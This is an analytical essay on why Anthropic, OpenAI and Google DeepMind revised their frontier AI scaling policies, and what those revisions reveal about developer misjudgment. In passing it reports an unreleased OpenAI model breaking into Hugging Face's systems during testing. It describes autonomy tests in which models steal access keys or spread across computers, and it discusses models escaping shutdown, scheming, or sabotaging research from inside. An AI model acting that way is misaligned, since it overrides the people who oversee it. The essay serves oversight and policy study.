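# Revisions of AI developers' own scaling policies as evidence of insider misjudgment

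## What a scaling policy is, and what a revision of one can show

A scaling policy is a set of safety rules that an AI company writes and publishes for itself. The company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and states which protections it must have before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that proposed the idea of scaling policies in 2023.

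Scaling policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since borrowed from them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks are a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, so how well a company drafts its own rules now matters outside the company too.

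All three companies have revised their rules. Sometimes a company changes a rule because the people who wrote it got something wrong, but it can also do so for reasons that have little to do with error. Telling these reasons apart takes some knowledge of how the rules work.

### How the rules work

Google DeepMind calls its most powerful foundation models "frontier models". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers train such a model on a very large body of data rather than designing its abilities one by one, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. A rule that depends on a model's abilities therefore needs further rules about testing.

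A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. In the first row of the main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The safeguards are a package that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Programs called classifiers screen for dangerous content, and only trusted users get exemptions. Testers, some of them paid per flaw they find, try to break through the screening. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the screening.

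OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger but measure it differently. METR's excerpts show that OpenAI asks whether the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". A model could plausibly cross one threshold without crossing the other.

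An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a safeguard: if a model can do X, the company will have protection Y in place or will not proceed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a promise of this form, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High, which requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model, and Critical, which requires them while the model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The words "or will not proceed" are the most important part of the commitment, because without them the company promises only to try harder when a model reaches the threshold.

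Whether testers find that a model has crossed a threshold depends on elicitation, their effort to bring out the most it can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers elicited it poorly. Testers can let the model reason step by step before it answers, let it try many times and keep the best attempt, or train it further on the dangerous task. OpenAI (2023) promised in its first framework to test versions tuned for misuse, with no safeguards on them. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the "if" in the commitment can appear unmet even when the model has crossed the threshold.

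The companies also need a rule for when to test again. One measure is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. If a developer uses 3 times the computation in a year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two such years, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which would happen about every four months at the pace in Anthropic's example. But effective compute may miss some improvements. OpenAI observed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

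Each company applies its own rules and can amend them. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission, but can approve the changes without the trust's consent.

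### The versions so far

Anthropic dates the versions of its policy in a changelog at the end of the document, and Google DeepMind lists its versions on a web page. The dates for OpenAI come from the documents themselves and from the August 2026 announcement.

| Year | Anthropic: RSP | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (19 September) | Beta (18 December) | |
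| 2024 | 2.0 (15 October) | | 1.0 (17 May) |
| 2025 | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | Version 2 (15 April) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (22 September) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | Rewrite announced (18 August) | 3.1 (17 April) |

The 2026 entry for OpenAI needs explaining. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used the milder word "evolve" and called for an approach that goes beyond the current text. Version 2 stayed in use meanwhile, and on 1 September OpenAI applied it to designate a model as Critical for the first time (*Path to Astra*). Four weeks later, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices (*Towards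 safety cases for frontier AI training*). The table leaves out a separate document on legal compliance that OpenAI (2026) published in May, because the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The number of versions is a poor measure of how much went wrong. Anthropic issued five versions in under five months of 2026. It called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and the changes in 3.1 mostly clarifications. A company that numbers and logs every small edit will look more changeable than one that saves its edits for a single large revision.

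### The claim about builders' knowledge

The case for letting developers write these rules rests on their practical knowledge. People who train frontier models know things that outsiders mostly have to guess, such as how long a round of tests takes, which prompting methods raise a score, or how much a security measure hinders the engineers who work under it. OpenAI appealed to this knowledge in 2023, when it introduced its first framework by citing its "practical experience" of releasing models step by step and presented the document as a distillation of what it had learned about safe development. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) expressed a related hope that its experience of running its own policy would help other companies write theirs.

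Neither company wrote that nobody else could do the job, and neither did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a recent essay on pacing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The claim that nobody else could do the job still has practical consequences, because developers now draft law as well as company policy. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and judged it not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

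The claim that builders know useful things that a rule-writer needs is hard to deny, and no number of revisions would refute it. Revisions are evidence about the more ambitious claim that this knowledge is enough to produce rules that work, or at least makes builders the best people available to write them. A workable rule also requires forecasting what models will be able to do in two years and what the company itself will be willing to do by then. It is not obvious that training models teaches anyone to forecast either.

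The companies can fairly reply that they never promised to get everything right the first time. OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" in 2023, and both it and Anthropic describe their policies as living documents. This is a good defense when a company moves a threshold it had described as a rough guess, but a very weak one when it changes a firm promise to run certain tests by a certain date. Nor can the defense excuse every change, because then nothing could ever count as a mistake.

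### Five explanations of a revision

Sometimes a policy is revised because its writers made a wrong forecast. Showing this requires a written record of the old expectation, or an old rule that makes little sense without it, and an event that contradicted it. An unusually clear case came in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such an error counts heavily against the ambitious claim, since it concerns the company's own model in the company's own tests, where builders should have their greatest advantage. A wrong guess about the whole field three years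 ahead would count against it less, unless outsiders guessed better.

Vague wording leads to a different kind of revision. Honest readers disagree about what the rule requires, and a new version adopts one reading, which the company says it meant all along. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in what models can do or doubling researchers' productivity, and the second need not double the first. Anthropic replied in April that it had meant the first. Such a fault is stronger evidence that builders drafted the rule badly than that they misunderstood their models. But the two are hard to separate when the wording is vague because nobody knows how to measure what it describes. In July Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

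The best evidence that a company failed to meet a duty is a numerical rule and a record of what the company did. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late, disclosed the fact, and lengthened the interval to six months. A revision deserves suspicion when it comes soon after a lapse and changes the rule so that the same conduct would have complied. But Anthropic also wrote that the old text had defined the interval ambiguously, and that the short interval pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The episode therefore fits more than one explanation. A missed duty may mean that the company was careless, or that the people who wrote the policy misjudged what their colleagues could deliver, and only the second explanation bears on what AI builders know.

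Changed incentives or politics can lead a company to abandon a rule that was clear and that it could have kept. This is the likely explanation when the company cites rivals, markets or governments, and when the change loosens the rule shortly before it would have begun to hurt the company. Anthropic gave such a reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Laws can also change incentives. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, which gives it a new motive to promise less. Revisions of this kind raise the question of whether people with technical knowledge and a product to sell will keep a rule once it hurts their business, but they don't cast doubt on that knowledge.

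The remaining possibility is ordinary improvement, in which the old rule worked and the company found a better one. In that case, the company would probably announce the change before any rule became hard to follow, and would add duties or sharpen methods without quietly dropping anything. Anthropic's version 3.2, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, fits this description. OpenAI (2025) also appears to fit it, since the company gave notice in February of that year, two months before its second version, of a revision based on real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. Improvement of this sort counts in the builders' favor, because practical knowledge should develop through learning by doing. But a company can describe almost any change as an improvement. Anthropic introduced its October 2024 version as "more flexible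 and nuanced", and the missed deadline appears in the log entry of the same date.

### Why an admission weighs more than a change

All five explanations predict that the text will change, so a change alone is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. An admission can distinguish between them, because companies prefer to report progress and seldom confess to a fault they did not have. Here an admission means a statement by the company, or by a named author of the policy, that an earlier rule was unworkable or vague, or that the company failed to meet it.

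To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a company whose rule failed admits it half of the time, and that a company whose rule was sound wrongly admits failure one time in fifty. An admission then multiplies the odds that the rule failed by 25 (0.50 divided by 0.02). A revision alone leaves the odds about the same if both companies would have revised their policies eventually anyway. If a company admits no fault, the odds that its rule failed fall by roughly half (0.50 divided by 0.98), which is not enough to show that the rule was sound.

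Admissions also differ in how much they concede. With "three days late", the company disclosed a fact it could have kept to itself. Anthropic's (2026) remark, when announcing version 3.0, that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings is by itself a very small concession. In August 2026 OpenAI recalled that it had first published its framework well before models came near their present abilities. This isn't clearly a concession, because it fits a wrong forecast and ordinary ageing equally well.

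A company's own account of what was wrong with its policy calls for more caution. Anthropic now writes that listing specific controls for future levels of ability proved "overly rigid". That may well be true, but it is also the finding that leaves the company with the most freedom, so it is weaker evidence than an admission that only hurts the company.

Finally, the number of faults a company admits depends partly on how thoroughly it records its revisions. Anthropic publishes a changelog that goes back to version 1.0 and explains most entries. Google DeepMind's page lists four version numbers with their dates, and the explanations are in other documents. Counting admitted faults would make Anthropic look the worst of the three companies, partly because it recorded the most.

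## Anthropic's rules on testing and on defining safety levels in advance

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP sorted AI models into safety levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous pathogens. The company placed Claude 2, its newest model in September 2023, at ASL-2. Models at that level show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what an attacker could find with a search engine. Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3, and it was still preparing the protections that level required, so it needed tests that would warn it in time to stop training.

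### What version 1.0 required

A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. A model also qualified if someone could bring out such an ability with further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what an attacker could achieve with just under $1 million of fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. Anthropic noted that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals within that budget.

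In version 1.0, this rule is part of the definition of a dangerous model. Anthropic later summarised it as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", which makes it sound like a target for how much compute testers use. The original definition is more demanding, because testers who use the 1% and find nothing haven't shown that a cleverer attacker would also find nothing.

Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. The tests had to trigger before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of six times the effective compute. If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company would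 write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic later said that the board had to approve the tests in advance, but version 1.0 is less clear. The board had to approve changes to that document, which contained five sample tests of autonomy that Anthropic called placeholders and expected to change substantially. It contained no finished tests for biological weapons, because the company was still developing them with outside experts. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models.

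### The arithmetic of the buffer

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the test should trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, the test doesn't trigger, and Anthropic doesn't test again until effective compute has quadrupled to 396. The test then triggers while the model is still well short of 600. Training could continue while the testers finish their work, as long as effective compute grew by no more than half. Anthropic said it made the sixfold margin larger than the fourfold interval to allow for this.

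The guarantee can fail if the true margin is smaller than the interval between tests. Suppose the testers misjudge and their test triggers at 200 units, so the margin is threefold instead of sixfold. A model tested at 199 units would not trigger the test, and the next test would come at 796, well past the danger point. If the test instead triggers at 20 units, safety does not suffer, but the company loses money because it has to pause training on a model that is thirty times below the danger point.

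Testers can set the trigger correctly only if they know which score today corresponds to a dangerous ability at six times the compute. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, and Anthropic proposed to track effective compute with such measures. But the average error can fall smoothly while a particular skill, such as planning the steps of a biological attack, goes from useless to useful over a narrow range of compute. For the autonomy tests, Anthropic implemented the margin by setting the pass mark at 50% of the tasks. It called this conservative but gave no calculation connecting 50% to a factor of six.

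Anthropic knew this was difficult. In version 1.0 it wrote that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and that it had "aimed" for a sixfold margin. Eight months later, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes the next generation unusually hard to anticipate. It said it hoped to make precise predictions in the future.

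Even so, an Anthropic employee cited the sixfold buffer in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the *Reflections*. The employee argued that it was reasonable to continue training almost regardless of how likely the next round of tests was to trigger, partly because the buffer still lay between the warning tests and real danger.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024, when it replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls.

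| Rule in version 1.0 | What Anthropic did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished one round three days late | A clearer definition of the interval, now six months |
| Measure autonomy by the tasks listed in the policy | Replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy | Clearer wording, and an intention to resolve ambiguities early |
| Use elicitation close to the best available | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Systematic tracking of such gaps |
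| Make tests trigger with a sixfold margin | Did not explicitly design the tests in one domain for that margin | Informal forecasts instead of a fixed margin |

The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance.

The late tests were a trivial matter in themselves, and the old rule was partly to blame for the delay. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that version 1.0 implied each round had to finish within three months of the last one, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows how long a round will take. Under version 2.0, a full round begins once effective compute has risen fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated, and it should ideally finish within about a month. This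 fixes the drafting fault, but it could have been fixed without a longer interval. Anthropic justified the longer interval with a separate complaint about rushed testing.

The longer interval also let a model improve more between tests. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run had been worth a threefold rise in effective compute per year, which works out to 1.32-fold over three months and 1.73-fold over six. A model just short of both triggers could therefore gain 4 × 1.32 = 5.3-fold between tests under the old interval, which is within a sixfold margin, but 4 × 1.73 = 6.9-fold under the new one, which exceeds it. This calculation is crude, since it assumes that the two kinds of gain simply multiply and that only the main training run counts toward the fourfold trigger. Still, Anthropic doubled the interval in the same revision that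 dropped the margin, which would probably have been too small for the new interval anyway.

Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for now but found the new wording too loose. Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether a full round of testing was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, more than six months would pass without a full round.

The dispute about the placeholder tasks concerned two passages in version 1.0. The main text defined the autonomy threshold as 50% success on the tasks listed in an appendix, but the appendix called those tasks examples. One task was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal customers' access keys, and another was to write a program that would spread an AI agent across badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. Stein-Perlman at first denied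 that the text was ambiguous and accused Anthropic of misdescribing its threshold, but withdrew the criticism after another reader analyzed the wording. That reader took the threshold to cover a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and the five in the appendix to be only a sample.

The same reader noticed a worse problem. If the five tasks are a fair sample, a model that can do exactly half of the wider class has an even chance of passing each one, so it will pass at least three of the five only half of the time (16 of the 32 possible outcomes). Unless the lenient pass rule makes up for it, that is a poor detection rate at the level where the test should give a warning. Developers with long experience of testing models wrote this rule, and the flaw is an error in elementary statistics. When a rule is unclear, version 2.0 lets the chief executive or the officer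 in charge of the policy decide what it means until the next update.

The gaps in elicitation are harder to blame on the policy's drafting, because version 1.0 clearly called for techniques close to the best that Anthropic knew. Some tests didn't let the model reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic called these techniques "basic", so its researchers knew about them but the company failed to apply them.

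The company added that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman didn't believe this and quoted an earlier Anthropic report, in which the testers of Claude 3 expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy then said that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring them over. Stein-Perlman agreed with the second point. The employee conceded more than the company had, and was probably more accurate.

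Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how to follow its own buffer rule. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because, for now, abilities improve fairly smoothly as models grow. This is in some tension with its warning in May that emergent abilities make the next generation hard to anticipate. In version 2.0, it kept a precise buffer as an aspiration and asked its teams for informal estimates of how results would change before the next round of tests.

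This is stronger evidence of insider misjudgment than the three late days. If training models teaches a company anything that outsiders can't easily learn, it should be how its next model will compare with its last one. Yet Anthropic's practical experience didn't stop it from writing a number into its policy that it had no reliable way to check, because the science was unsolved. Outsiders had no method either, so this isn't evidence that they would have written a better rule.

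### Arguments in place of fixed tests

Under version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped fixing tests in advance. Instead, it had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would judge the case and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model. According to Anthropic, fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

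Five months earlier, the company had made a good argument for the old approach in the *Reflections*. It wrote that it had tried to specify in advance which test results would be intolerable, because clear commitments help to resist commercial pressure to relax standards, and it accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude. A fixed test protects against the company's own motives in a way that a written argument judged by its executives does not.

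Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected to the change on similar grounds. In remarks that a commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he argued that the company had moved from precise definitions to a policy of "trust us", and that he had expected the rules to become more specific as the company gained experience. One reply was that version 1.0 had never been very precise, since even its 50% pass mark rested on tasks that Anthropic called illustrative. Another commenter found the new rules clearer on some important points, such as which attackers the company must be able to keep out. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that the first policy was less precise than the people who praised its precision believed, which is a criticism of its authors too.

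### The autonomous replication threshold

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic trained it further, unless the company could show that the test was too cautious. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test for more serious abilities, including the ability to automate AI research, which received its own threshold. It would also "aim" to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

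Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the old trigger as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that autonomy at that level would not require ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 1.0 already contained the case against the threshold. In it, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive in the real world by itself or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. Anthropic saw only a "small risk" that a stolen copy might survive and spread after later improvements. The charitable reading is that the company preferred a threshold that might be too low to having none at all. That would have been reasonable, and needing to correct the threshold later would count as only a mild error. But in 2023 Anthropic described only the tasks as placeholders and presented the threshold as part of the definition of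 ASL-3. Readers did not learn how tentative the threshold was until thirteen months later.

The timing is somewhat suspicious. No model had crossed the old threshold, so no pause was due, but Anthropic's own testers had thought one might come soon. In a report on Claude 3 Opus, which a commenter quoted under the *Reflections*, they estimated a roughly 30% chance that the model would pass the autonomy warning test after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. Passing would have required the company to pause until it had ASL-3 safeguards or a harder test. An employee cautioned against reading much into the figure, because the forecasters were partly unsure which tests the next round would use.

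An honest correction would look much the same here as a convenient one. In Anthropic's favour, its stated reason agrees with what it wrote about the danger in 2023, before the threshold could hold it back. But the change left a gap. Stein-Perlman observed that version 2.0 contained almost nothing about a model escaping or scheming against its developers, apart from a parenthetical note that autonomous replication might deserve attention.

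### The promise to define the next level first

Anthropic thought that definitions of all future safety levels written in 2023 would soon be out of date, so it promised to stay one level ahead. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define ASL-4 later, but it worded the deadline in two ways. In the overview of version 1.0, it promised a definition "by the time we reach ASL-3". In the list of commitments, it promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it first trained ASL-3 models, and explained that this meant before it continued training after the ASL-3 tests triggered. The second wording is stricter because the ASL-3 tests trigger before a model reaches ASL-3. It would also have forced Anthropic to pause if the ASL-4 tests weren't ready.

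Anthropic repeated the promise in the *Reflections*, committing to publish the limits of the ASL-3 safeguards before doing anything that required those safeguards. Version 2.0 weakened the promise. Anthropic still planned to add the ASL-4 thresholds and test models against them, but by the time it released a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, rather than before training it.

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that keeping it would make the policy needlessly complex, since capability thresholds don't divide neatly into separate levels. A model might be close to a dangerous ability in biology but far from one in autonomy, so there is no single moment when it reaches ASL-4. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also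 promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it.

The explanation is plausible, and it amounts to an admission that the scheme of levels, copied from biology, suited AI badly. Laboratories can assign known pathogens to the highest biosafety levels, whereas Anthropic was defining levels for systems that nobody had built, as it pointed out in 2023. (In 2026 it stopped defining such levels for future models.) But the explanation doesn't fully justify the change. Anthropic could have kept the promise for each ability separately, for example by publishing the next biology threshold and its tests before a model reached the current one. It did part of this in version 2.1, which added thresholds beyond ASL-3 for weapons and AI research but left the description of ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

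Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released the model without defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do, and had dropped the promise without clearly telling the public. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely noted this in the article but answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

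Anthropic was right about the thresholds. It is harder to settle whether the company ever broke the promise while it was in force. Anthropic would have breached the strict wording only if the ASL-3 tests had triggered on a model before the company dropped the promise, and the company had kept training that model. Lovely's article gives no date for either event. A reader of Obsolete on the Effective Altruism Forum raised another possible defence, that Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them, so perhaps the model hadn't technically reached ASL-3. That defence might hold under the looser 2023 wording, but not under the stricter wording, which made a triggered warning enough.

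The complaint about notice is partly right. Anthropic disclosed the change and its reason in the policy document, and Lovely corrected the article to mention a marked-up copy that discussed the change. But on the web page where it announces new versions, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates". It mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds there, but not the older promise that this commitment replaced.

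## Anthropic's security standard for model weights

Anthropic amended its policy again six weeks after publishing version 2.1. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about which employees the ASL-3 security measures had to stop from stealing a model. On 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

### What a thief gains

In its report on protecting AI models, the public policy nonprofit RAND (2024) focused on the weights because they contain the result of nearly everything a developer spends. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed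 with securing LLM model weights* that an attacker who gets the whole file has the whole neural network.

The thief also avoids the developer's screening, and the developer can't get the copy back. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Weights are nevertheless easier to guard than some other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

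RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* with a founder of the security firm Irregular. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
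| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

Companies don't publish where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Anthropic's ASL numbers belong to a separate scale, so a company that meets ASL-3 doesn't necessarily meet SL3.

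### Whom Anthropic had to stop

In version 1.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to store ASL-3 models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could not steal them "without significant expense". The promise about non-state attackers covered all of them, including employees, except about ten groups with the resources of a state. Several of the measures Anthropic listed were aimed at employees. Sensitive actions would need more than one person's approval, staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and an in-house team of mock attackers would test for insider threats.

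In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this list of measures with a list of attackers. The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against politically motivated hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. It no longer required Anthropic to stop state programs that targeted it specifically, or "highly sophisticated" employees whom a state had recruited. The company described this change as a clarification, but it also weakened the standard against states, because version 1.0 required theft to be expensive even for a state that singled out Anthropic.

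On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting the standard. Under these plans, nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval.

Anthropic did not change the footnote on insiders in version 2.1. In version 2.2, which it announced as a "minor revision", Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and a basic insider as anyone who has neither. Anthropic therefore still had to stop employees without such access, but not those who had it or could request it. RAND's scale first includes insiders at SL3, so by that scale the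 exclusion left a gap in ASL-3.

### The technical reason

Anthropic explained the exclusion in its changelog by addressing the two dangers for which it required ASL-3 security. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

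The point about sabotage seems largely right, since a model that works inside the company is already where it could do the damage. The point about weapons is weaker, because a single thief who posted the weights online would give everybody a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. A jailbreak may well be a more likely route to that outcome. But Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, perhaps within days, while a leak is permanent, so theft could account for more of the risk even if it is less likely.

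It also isn't very reassuring that only a few employees could take the weights. If 50 people could take them and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year (both numbers are invented), the chance of a theft would be about 5% per year. Outsiders don't have the information to judge whether the real figure is much lower. Anthropic does, but it gave no estimate in the changelog.

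It is also unclear why the argument came so late. Anthropic had described the weapons threshold in the same words in October 2024, when it put employees in scope. If its reasoning is correct, its standard had been too strict for seven months, and it missed a chance to say so in version 2.1. However, Anthropic did not separate out the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, the one the sabotage argument concerns, until version 2.1, so part of the reasoning may have been new.

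### Eight days

Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it fits an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one. A company that is about to certify its compliance will read the standard line by line, and that is when it would discover a requirement that its threat models don't support or one that it can't meet.

The best way to tell these apart would be to know the state of Anthropic's defenses on 13 May. If employees with access to the weights already could not realistically steal them, the company didn't need the change, and the technical reason is probably the true one. If they could, the old footnote would have required equivalent interim protections before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the new footnote removed that requirement. The first internal proposal for the change would also help, since a February memo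 about threat models would support the company's account, while a May memo about unfinished security work would not.

Anthropic's later conduct is a weaker test. If it had excluded these employees only for lack of time, one might expect it to include them again once it had caught up. In version 3.0, Anthropic again covered malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and said a developer should be able to restrain even its chief executive. But it did so in its recommendations to the industry, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. This is consistent both with the view that insiders matter more as models become more dangerous and with the view that stopping them is hard and Anthropic would prefer not to promise it.

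### Two readings among the staff

Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, wrote in a personal account of it that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. He had worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

On the strict reading, even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considered this unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. On the lenient reading, the company wasn't trying to stop such employees at all. Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, one of the measures it had focused on.

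Karnofsky is a named author of the policy, and his admission suggests that Anthropic could not have satisfied the strict reading in May 2025. The obstacle he names is time, which doesn't appear in the changelog. He did not say that this was why the footnote changed, and a requirement can be both unnecessary and too hard to meet. Still, his admission makes the purely technical explanation look less likely than it does from the changelog alone.

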